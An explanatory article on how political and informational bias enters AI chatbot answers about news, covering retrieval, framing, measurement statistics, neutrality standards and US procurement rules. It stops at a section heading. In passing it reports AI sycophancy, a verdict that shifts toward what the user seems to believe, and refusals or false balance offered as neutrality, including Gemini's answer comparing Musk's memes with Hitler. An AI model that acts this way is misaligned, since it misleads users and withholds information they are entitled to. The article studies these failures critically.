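# Types of bias in language model answers about news and contested topics

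## How chatbots answer news questions and where bias can enter

An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Most chatbots can also search the web, so they can answer questions about events that happened after their training. Bias in an answer is a systematic tilt towards one side, actor or viewpoint, rather than a random mistake. Slant is the direction of that tilt, such as left or right in US politics.

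The categories for describing this tilt come from research on human journalism. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) separates selection bias (which topics, events and perspectives an outlet covers, and how prominently) from framing bias (how it presents them). Its example of selection is the New York Times, which ran ten front-page articles about Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. Even if every article was accurate, running all ten was an editorial choice. The paper counts both a text's tone and the details it leaves out as framing bias. It is useful to distinguish framing in the narrower sense, meaning wording, tone and emphasis, from informational bias, which sways the reader through which true facts appear. The paper also counts false balance, the even-handed presentation of plainly unequal views, as a bias, which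 is hard to spot because it looks like neutrality. People disagree about what neutrality would require of a chatbot.

### How many people get news from chatbots

A small but fast-growing share of people get news from chatbots. In the United States, 15% of adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), which is based on an August 2026 survey of 5,166 people. Only 3% do so often, and 65% never do. Use is highest among people aged 30 to 49 (20%) and lowest among those 65 and over (8%), and is almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news. In six countries the institute has tracked since 2024, the share using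 chatbots for news rose from 3% to 6% to 9%, according to Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Fewer US adults (8%) were using chatbots for information about the midterms, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

These figures leave out people who see AI answers without seeking them out. According to Simon, 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the previous week. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google produced an AI Overview, its written summary on the results page, for 51.5% of a sample of real users' searches, and more often when the search was a question. Google doesn't show these summaries for some breaking news, but the Reuters Institute found them on searches for the background to a news story.

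The most common use of chatbots for news is asking follow-up questions (42% of users), and a third of users ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Across 27 markets, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% of people say they always or often click through to the source, which is fewer than half of the users. Readers who do not click through are unlikely to notice what an answer left out, and many may not suspect a problem. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes a small interview study in which all twenty participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. One reason participants gave was that they found AI less biased.

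### From the question to the answer

Consider an invented case. The city of Norvale capped rents two years ago, and a reader asks a chatbot: "Has Norvale's rent cap worked?"

The chatbot normally writes its own search terms, often several sets, instead of sending the user's question to a search engine word for word. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of two searches per question for Claude and four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek ran several searches at once, while Claude ran one at a time over more rounds. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.2 Instant searched for the user's exact words in 5.5% of answers, and the 5.3 and 5.5 versions did so in none. A slower "thinking" version averaged almost twelve searches per answer.

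This rewriting is the earliest point where bias can enter. A search for "Norvale rent cap housing shortage" will bring up different pages from a search for "Norvale rent cap tenant savings", and the reader usually has no reason to check which one the chatbot ran. The reader's own wording can also introduce bias. "Why has the rent cap failed?" is a loaded prompt, a question that assumes a disputed claim, and search terms that repeat the assumption will tend to find pages that share it. Bias can also come from the language of the search. For questions in Chinese, the two newer Instant versions searched only in English about two thirds of the time.

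The next step is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for pages and reads them before answering. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on the visibility of brands in AI answers, points out that ranking and text limits can remove some of the pages a search finds before the model writes anything. Bias enters here through the selection of sources. If the remaining pages about Norvale come mostly from landlords' associations, the answer will probably favour those associations' views, even if the model summarises each page faithfully.

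The best evidence on this step comes from a study of accuracy, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC reporting in six languages, and each chatbot had web search switched on. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5% went wrong at retrieval, because the chatbot either found nothing adequate (38.8%) or found a page on the same topic with different details (32.7%). When the models found the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer. The study did not test whether slant also arises mainly at retrieval, but it does suggest that the choice of pages deserves as much attention as how the answer is written.

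That choice depends partly on law and contracts. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap at least as much to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, and to which companies respect them, as to search quality. Two readers who ask different chatbots the same question can therefore get answers based on different outlets for reasons unrelated to the news.

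The pages retrieved contain far more than a short answer can hold, so the model has to pick facts from them. Suppose they report four findings about Norvale:

- Rents in flats under the cap fell by 4%.
- Evictions fell by a fifth.
- Builders started 30% fewer rental flats.
- Rents in flats outside the cap rose by 9%.

Supporters of the cap would stress the fall in rents and evictions, while opponents would stress the drop in building and the rise in rents elsewhere. Informational bias enters when a chatbot chooses which of these facts to emphasize. Bias can also enter when it fails to weigh its sources. Nick Hagar, a Northwestern University researcher quoted by CJR, has found that models do not properly distinguish the expertise and credibility of their sources. A chatbot may therefore give a landlords' press release as much weight as an official housing survey.

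The model selects wording along with facts. "Tenant protection", "rent cap" and "price control" can all name the same Norvale policy, and a fall in building can be described as "a side effect" or "the price that future tenants will pay". This is framing, which also covers which finding comes first and which goes in a subordinate clause. This stage also determines how much space each side's arguments get (balance) and whether the answer ends with the model's own verdict. If that verdict shifts towards what the user seems to believe, the fault is sycophancy, and the slant varies by user.

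Finally, an answer can fail at attribution, which means telling the reader correctly who made a claim. If it says "The city has 2,000 fewer homes because of the cap" without adding that this is the landlords' association's estimate, the estimate reads as established fact, and readers don't know to discount it. Links alone are not enough, since some people in the interview study took the name of a familiar outlet as proof that an answer was sound, often without opening the page. Among the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, those that cited sources more often were not significantly more accurate, though a sample of six could easily miss a real relationship.

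### Bias and factual error

A fact-check cannot detect every bias. An answer based on the Norvale figures might say, "Since the cap took effect, rents in the flats it covers have fallen by 4% and evictions have dropped by a fifth." Both statements are true, but a reader would conclude that the policy had succeeded, because the answer omits the slump in building and the rise in rents elsewhere. An answer that gave all four findings in even wording but dated the cap to March, when it began in May, would be wrong without favouring either side.

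The word "systematic" in the definition means that a tilt has to persist over many answers. A single lopsided answer therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot is biased, since the next ten might lean the other way. Suppose a chatbot misstates one of the Norvale figures in 100 of several thousand answers. If the mistakes are random, about 50 should favor the cap, typically give or take five (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5). A split of 53 to 47 can be explained by chance, but a split of 85 to 15 is seven standard deviations from even, so those errors are biased.

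One mistake in the Stanford study shows how a factual error can be part of a pattern of bias. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) recounts how a chatbot was asked about a BBC Hindi article, which said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the usual international figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. The error favours no political camp, and 10% would be defensible as general knowledge. But Suzgun and colleagues saw chatbots from all four companies they tested make similar substitutions, using English pages in place of Hindi ones, and this pattern is a bias in source selection. The researchers ran every question from servers in the United States, which may have made the chatbots favour English sources more than they would for a user in India.

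Other studies look for slant rather than factual errors. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) sorts US political issues into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and tests whether search results and chatbot answers give each category an equal 20%. This method can detect slant even when every sentence is true. But the result depends on treating equal shares as the standard, and someone who thinks coverage should follow voters' concerns would choose a different one. The test also used only four or five queries per chatbot, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of any model.

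### How researchers measure bias in thousands of answers

The traditional method is human annotation, in which people read each text and label it according to written instructions. This is slow, and the Stanford study alone produced 12,600 answers. Many researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model instructed to grade other models' answers. To check its accuracy, they have people label a sample and compare the model's labels with the human ones, which serve as gold labels. Haider and colleagues use a similar method for newspaper articles. A model labels hundreds of articles a day, and trained annotators review a random sample of its labels.

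Simple accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Suppose the gold labels mark 20 of 100 answers as slanted. A judge that flags 30 answers, 15 of them correctly, agrees with the humans on 80 of the 100. But a judge that never flags anything also agrees on 80. Three other measures expose the difference:

- **Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 15 out of 30, or 0.50.
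- **Recall** is the share of the truly slanted answers that the judge finds, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.60. It is high only when both are high.

The judge that never flags anything has a recall of zero.

Gold labels are only as good as the people who make them, and people often disagree about slant. Researchers therefore have two or more raters label the same answers and ask how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. For two raters the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

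κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 80% of answers and each flags 20% as slanted. If they flagged at random, they would both flag an answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is only "fair" on the scale that researchers commonly use. Kappa is low because Ben flags only half of the answers that Anna flags. Out of 100 answers, they both flag 10, Anna alone flags another 10, and Ben alone flags another 10. If each had flagged half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60, so percentage agreement means little unless we also know how often each person flags answers.

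Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a graded scale, it can also count a disagreement between "slightly left" and "strongly left" as smaller than one between left and right.

Agreement between judge models depends heavily on the task. When Suzgun and colleagues had three judge models decide whether 850 written answers matched a reference answer, the judges were unanimous on 94.7% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.915. When three judge models sorted the wrong answers into eight causes, they were unanimous on only 54.5%, so the study's breakdown of errors is less certain than its accuracy scores. Deciding whether an answer is slanted is probably more like sorting causes than like matching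 a reference. Agreement between models also cannot replace gold labels, since models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake.

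## What an unbiased answer would be

Measuring bias requires a standard for what an unbiased answer would look like. Most research relies on one of four standards: equal treatment of mirrored requests, equal approval from people on opposing sides, proportion to the evidence, or conformity to professional editorial rules. Another is equal shares for every category of issue. The same answer can meet one of these standards and fail another.

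### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for an essay in favour of voter ID laws, and another asks for an essay against them. The argument for equal treatment has two premises: the chatbot has no reason to help one user more than the other when their requests differ only in political side, and a chatbot that treats such pairs alike favours neither side. Anthropic tests its Claude models with such paired prompts. The method is attractive because nobody has to decide whether voter ID laws are a good idea.

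The premise about reasons runs into trouble because two requests can be worded almost identically and still differ in merit. "Argue that vaccines cause autism" and "Argue that vaccines do not cause autism" differ by two words, but only one of the resulting essays can be both persuasive and accurate. A defender can solve this by limiting the standard to questions that the evidence leaves open, but somebody must then decide which questions those are, which is the kind of judgement the method seemed to make unnecessary.

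Equal treatment also does not rule out favouritism. A chatbot that refused both essays would treat the two users alike, and so would one that wrote both essays well but sided with opponents of voter ID whenever a user asked an open question about the subject. It is best to treat equality between pairs as necessary but not sufficient, and to test open questions separately.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

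Another approach is to ask readers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans compare pairs of chatbot answers and judge their political slant, without knowing which models had written them. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, while the average slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

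One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that it should, because execution gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged the answer left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and better. These answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, so readers may partly have been rewarding a cautious tone. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later run, on models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality.

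A refusal has no slant, so a lack of slant is not enough to make an answer good. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most neutral answer is the one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal measure. This argument assumes that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that people's approval of an answer measures this trust.

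Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer, each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The most neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, which Stray and colleagues call the point of maximum equal approval. Without the restriction to the frontier, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

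The researchers chose 20 US issues that turn on values, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also answered each question from each side's perspective and wrote a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 US participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing where it came from. They answered seven rating questions per answer, so the resulting dataset, PARETO, holds 208,152 ratings.

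Average approval over the 20 issues was as follows, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
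| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered approval by about 0.06, or roughly 8%, among people who agreed with the one-sided answer, and raised it by 0.21 among people on the other side. The drop was larger for some groups, such as 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to disapproval of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of issues, and no other answer was the most neutral on more than 15%. Grok's default was just as even but less popular with both sides, which is why it rarely reached the frontier. The balanced answer's scores were still below 0.75, so both sides approved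 of it only mildly.

Both studies found that most models lean left by default, but they differ over Grok, which came out as the most left-slanted model in Hall's late-summer run. The studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so the disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong.

One objection to making trust the goal is that people can trust a wrong answer. For example, an answer might win equal approval by leaving out a true fact that one side dislikes. Stray and colleagues doubt this would happen, because they expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side and weak ones from their own. They leave the question to future research, and PARETO can't settle it because its issues are about values. They also consider the objection that equal approval preserves the advantage of whichever side has more power. They reply that it gives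 a minority as much say as a majority, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful.

Approval is also a doubtful measure of trust, because people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as hostile to them. Participants in PARETO rated an answer that took their own side about as fair as one that gave both views, with the balanced answer scoring at most 2% lower on average. The standard still works only because it also counts the ratings of people on the other side, who do notice when an answer is one-sided.

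### Proportion to the evidence

Approval ratings and mirrored requests cannot show whether an answer is true. Under the standard of proportion to the evidence, an unbiased answer gives each position as much weight as the evidence for it warrants. This standard assumes that evidence supports some answers better than others, that readers ask questions to find out which, and that somebody can judge the strength of that support reliably.

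Ignoring the evidence leads to false balance between unequal positions. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed the fault. Free Systems says, as many people would, that a chatbot should set out the competing views when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

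Critics of the premise about evidence point out that many questions have no factual answer. For example, no study can establish how many eligible voters it is acceptable to turn away to stop one fraudulent vote. A defender of the premise can separate the factual part of a question from the part about values and apply the standard only to the facts. Stray and colleagues doubt that the two can be fully separated, because people's values affect which sources they believe. But the standard can still be applied where the factual part is clear, even if other cases are hard to classify.

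Deciding who should judge the evidence is harder. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall argues against leaving the job to AI companies, which have commercial interests and lack the expertise, or to governments, which have a stake in the result. Relying on an official body is risky, as the vaccine question shows. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had long stated that vaccines do not cause autism, but in November 2025 it changed its website to describe that statement as not based on evidence. A chatbot that relied only on the agency would have changed its answer too, although no new study had overturned the earlier ones.

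Forum AI's solution is a bipartisan group of experts whose judgements train a judge model. Hall advises Forum AI, so the proposal is partly a case for its product. Experts can also share blind spots. Elsewhere Hall warns against an expert "monoculture" and asks developers to publish how their models decide that a question is settled. The best reply to the objection is probably that no single judge is needed. If an answer names the studies it relies on, and independent bodies in several countries interpret them the same way, a reader has good reason to accept the conclusion even when one authority disagrees.

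### Professional editorial rules

News organisations have long had to report on disputes without being able to prove who is right. Their rules include attributing contested claims, giving people a chance to answer criticism, and keeping opinion out of news reports. The argument for using these rules is that they protect readers from slant and work equally well for a chatbot. NewsBench, a Chinese test of language models, turns editorial rules into exam questions.

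The history of journalism suggests that such rules are not timeless protections. Free Systems notes that in 1870, almost 90% of the urban US dailies that covered politics advertised their tie to a party. Neutral reporting became the norm only in the twentieth century. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, but critics said it led many to avoid controversy. Rules also differ between countries, and those written under censorship may protect the government more than the reader. In their defense, written rules are at least public, so readers can see what they require and argue against them, which they cannot do with an unstated preference.

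It is also unclear how well the rules transfer to chatbots. An editor has hours to decide whether a fringe view deserves a mention, and can consult colleagues who know the subject. Wikipedia's editors argue over the same decision article by article. A chatbot must make it in seconds, for any question a user types. Rules about the text itself, such as naming the source of a claim, carry over well, but those that depend on news judgement carry over less well. A chatbot also cannot ask the people it criticises for comment.

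### Voter ID and vaccines

Two questions bring out the differences: "Should voters have to show photo ID?" and "Do vaccines cause autism?"

| Standard | Voter ID | Vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Equally good essays for and against | Equally good essays for and against, unless someone first rules the question settled |
| Equal approval | Probably a short, strong case for each side | Whichever answer believers and non-believers like equally, true or not |
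| Proportion to the evidence | No verdict on the values, but a check on each side's factual claims | A plain no, with the reasons |
| Editorial rules | Both cases, with each claim attributed and checked | A plain no, with any dissent attributed and kept brief |

Under all the standards, the chatbot should not pick a winner on voter ID, but the standards differ on which facts it should include. Researchers have found very few cases of voters impersonating someone else at the polls, the fraud that ID checks can stop. Several large studies have also found that ID laws have little effect on turnout, which weakens a main argument of opponents. An answer in proportion to the evidence would include both findings. But a supporter of ID laws may see the sentence about fraud as slanted, and an opponent may see the sentence about turnout the same way, so the version with the highest equal approval may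 well omit both. That omission would be an informational bias, and neither side would have a reason to report it.

The disagreement is much sharper on vaccines. Large studies, including one of more than 650,000 Danish children, have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that started the scare. An answer that gave both sides equal weight would be false balance, even if both sides approved of it.

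Including views in an answer according to how many people hold them does not separate unpopular values from popular mistakes. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k sides, every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population could get one. If a fifth of people oppose voter ID laws and an eighth believe that vaccines cause autism, this rule would guarantee neither group a place in an answer with room for two sides, but would guarantee both a place in an answer with room for eight. Equal approval therefore suits questions of value, while questions of fact need a standard that refers to the evidence, and most political questions involve both.

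### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no chatbot could be perfectly neutral, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The midpoint between left and right is a political position too, so the spectrum has no neutral point.
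- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.
- Training data and the people who rate answers during training carry biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a lopsided answer by chance.

The point about chance is the weakest, since a random lean is not systematic. The claim that there is no neutral point has some empirical support. *Clash of Languages* found that its estimate of the neutral point varied more with the language of the prompt than with the model tested.

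Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer to it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or disclose its slant. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish its known biases. The eighth way is a market of many models with different slants, which users could compare.

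An answer can come closer to neutral even if no perfectly neutral answer exists, because comparing answers does not require an end point. For example, people can agree that one answer on the death penalty favours abolition more than another does, even if they could never agree on a perfectly neutral one.

Each approximation has a drawback. Refusals leave users uninformed, and presenting every view risks false balance. Labeling a slanted answer does not stop it from influencing people. Mirroring the user's politics is close to sycophancy and is neutral only in a very loose sense. In a test of models from 2024 and early 2025, Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. That is false balance only if one accepts the researchers' view that these rights are not open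 to debate.

Questionnaires that make a model agree or disagree rule out one of these approaches, which is to give several perspectives. This may help explain why they often produce left-leaning scores. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave several perspectives on all 84 of the paper's open-ended prompts.

### The US federal rules

The US government has set its own standard for the language models it buys. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) requires agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and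 not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

Truth-seeking is a version of the standard that answers should be proportionate to the evidence. The neutrality principle is harder to classify. Its rule for developers depends on their intentions, which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to verify, and doesn't cover accidental slant from training data. The order's only example of an ideology is also one whose opponents are mostly on the right.

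The implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), omits that example. This White House budget office memorandum of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using prompt pairs on political topics. The memorandum sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

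Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's letter on carrying out the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), is dated May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory.

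The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has softened the wording of its new contract clause, which became mandatory on 19 October while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the agency removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, though the agency can still request documentation tied to the principles. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. The budget office's memorandum will expire in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

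## Framing through wording and tone

A chatbot can slant an answer without changing any of its facts. Here is a neutral sentence about the Norvale rent cap, with two rewrites:

- **Neutral:** "Builders started 30% fewer rental flats after Norvale capped rents, the housing department said."
- **Against the cap:** "Starts of rental flats plunged 30% after Norvale imposed price controls, the housing department admitted."
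- **For the cap:** "Starts of rental flats eased by 30% after Norvale introduced tenant protections, the housing department noted."

All three give the same figure, the same order of events and the same source. The rewrites differ in their labels ("price controls", "tenant protections") and verbs. "Plunged" makes the fall sound alarming and "eased" makes it sound mild, while "admitted" implies that the department had something to hide. If the chatbot had left out the fall in building, that would be informational bias.

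Emotional tone can also frame an issue, as when "tenants" become "struggling families". A chatbot can also state an opinion as fact, as in "The cap was a mistake", instead of attributing it, as in "The landlords' association calls the cap a mistake." Many sentences mix fact and opinion, such as "The cap, a gift to existing tenants, took effect in May." *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses 3,575 news sentences, each judged by five expert annotators. The most common verdict was "factual" for 1,646 sentences, "mixed" for 1,043 and "writer's opinion" for 886.

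Wording and facts are harder to separate in real news. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, contrast a headline about a "reduction in funding for public services" with one about "heartless cutbacks" that leave thousands without essential services. The second headline changes the tone with the word "heartless" and also adds the fact that thousands of people lose services, and most studies of framing count both changes.

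A calm tone can also mislead. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles, and six people rated the originals and the edited versions without knowing which was which. The edits tended to make the tone more neutral, and the raters found the edited articles slightly more factual, by an average of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They also tended to rate polite articles as more truthful. The study is tiny, but it raises the possibility that a chatbot makes a weak or hostile claim more believable by phrasing it politely.

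### How researchers detect slanted wording

The simplest detectors of partisan wording count phrases. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares chatbots' language with two-word phrases that one US party uses in Congress much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. Such lists are easy to check, but they work poorly outside Congress. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a model trained on congressional phrases predicted legislators' ideology with a correlation of 0.85, but its scores for television news had a correlation of only 0.225 with human labels, explaining about 5% of the variation.

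Newer detectors learn from human-labelled examples. One widely used collection, BABE, contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets. Experts labelled each sentence as biased or not and marked the words responsible. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40, which is low but was the best for any such collection when BABE came out.

One reason for the disagreement is that "biased wording" can mean several things. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for linguistic bias from 1 to 6, giving each person one of three definitions. Ratings of the same 300 articles averaged 3.77 when linguistic bias was defined as biased word choice, 3.40 when it was defined as grammar that hides or highlights who is responsible, and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. Even people given the same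 definition barely agreed (alpha 0.17, against 0.56 for political bias). The definition affected language models' ratings more than people's, with the largest gap between definitions at 1.1 to 1.5 points for the four models tested and about 0.8 points for people. Two studies of slanted wording may therefore be measuring different things.

The next step is to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) trained four small language models on 80% of BABE and tested them on the rest. Training adjusts a model to bring its guesses about each sentence closer to the experts' labels. The best model, RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.85, averaged over biased and unbiased sentences. Without this training, three of the four models tested scored about 0.50, no better than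 guessing. These models had learned to judge whether one statement follows from another, and Fahs and colleagues suggest that this skill doesn't help because a loaded word often doesn't change what a sentence states.

The trained RoBERTa scored only 0.70 on BASIL, a set of 300 news articles from *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) annotated for both slanted wording and informational bias. The drop is partly an unfair measure of the classifier, because its training on BABE covered loaded words but not slanted choices of fact. Still, a high score on one collection is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

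Researchers can also skip the training and instruct a large language model to do the labelling, usually with a definition and a few examples. The results depend heavily on the instructions. When Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi asked GPT-4 whether headlines about gun violence were framed, rewording the request cut its F1 from 0.65 to 0.47. Adding a definition of framing narrowed the gap but did not close it. GPT-4 also tended to confuse emotion with framing. It flagged one plainly worded headline, which introduced a list of mass-shooting victims, because the subject was sad. It labelled 78% of clear-cut headlines correctly, but only 20% of 134 that a reviewer considered contested. The second figure is low partly because of the gold labels, some of which the researchers thought were wrong.

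Slanted text can also influence a model that is grading it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of models rated a Chinese headline differently for how misleading and how severe it was when its framing changed. Giving the models the full article greatly reduced the effect on severity ratings, so it makes sense to show a grading model the source as well as the answer.

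Researchers can make labels more reliable by taking the majority vote of several models. This removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not shared ones, such as labeling sad news as framed.

### Where classifiers disagree with human coders

Models agree well with people on some frames (recurring ways of presenting a topic) and poorly on others. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied US news coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak. Two researchers identified seven frames in the coverage and independently labelled 100 articles for each one. They then discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles. One researcher's final labels served as the reference for judging the models.

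The table gives the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the two people, and between each of two models and the gold labels. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small model, on 400 other labelled articles, and gave Claude Sonnet 4 only written instructions.

| Frame | Share of articles | People, before discussion | People, after discussion | DeBERTa | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
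| Personal stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Links to broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Preparedness and trust in institutions | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

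Claude did best on frames that are easy to recognise, such as a patient's own story or a dispute over the virus's name. It did worst on the preparedness frame, where a coder has to tell whether an article is arguing for a stronger response or against one. People found that frame difficult too, but discussion raised their agreement from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.74. Kunjar and colleagues tried giving language models human feedback or further training, but neither produced a similar improvement.

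Claude agreed with the gold labels 87% of the time on average, but this raw agreement is inflated because most frames are missing from most articles. The individual kappas are uncertain because only nine or ten articles contained the rarest frames. The comparison also favours the human coders, since one of them produced the gold labels. These frames are closer to themes than to loaded words, so the study is mainly evidence about how well models detect emphasis.

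### How often model summaries contain a frame

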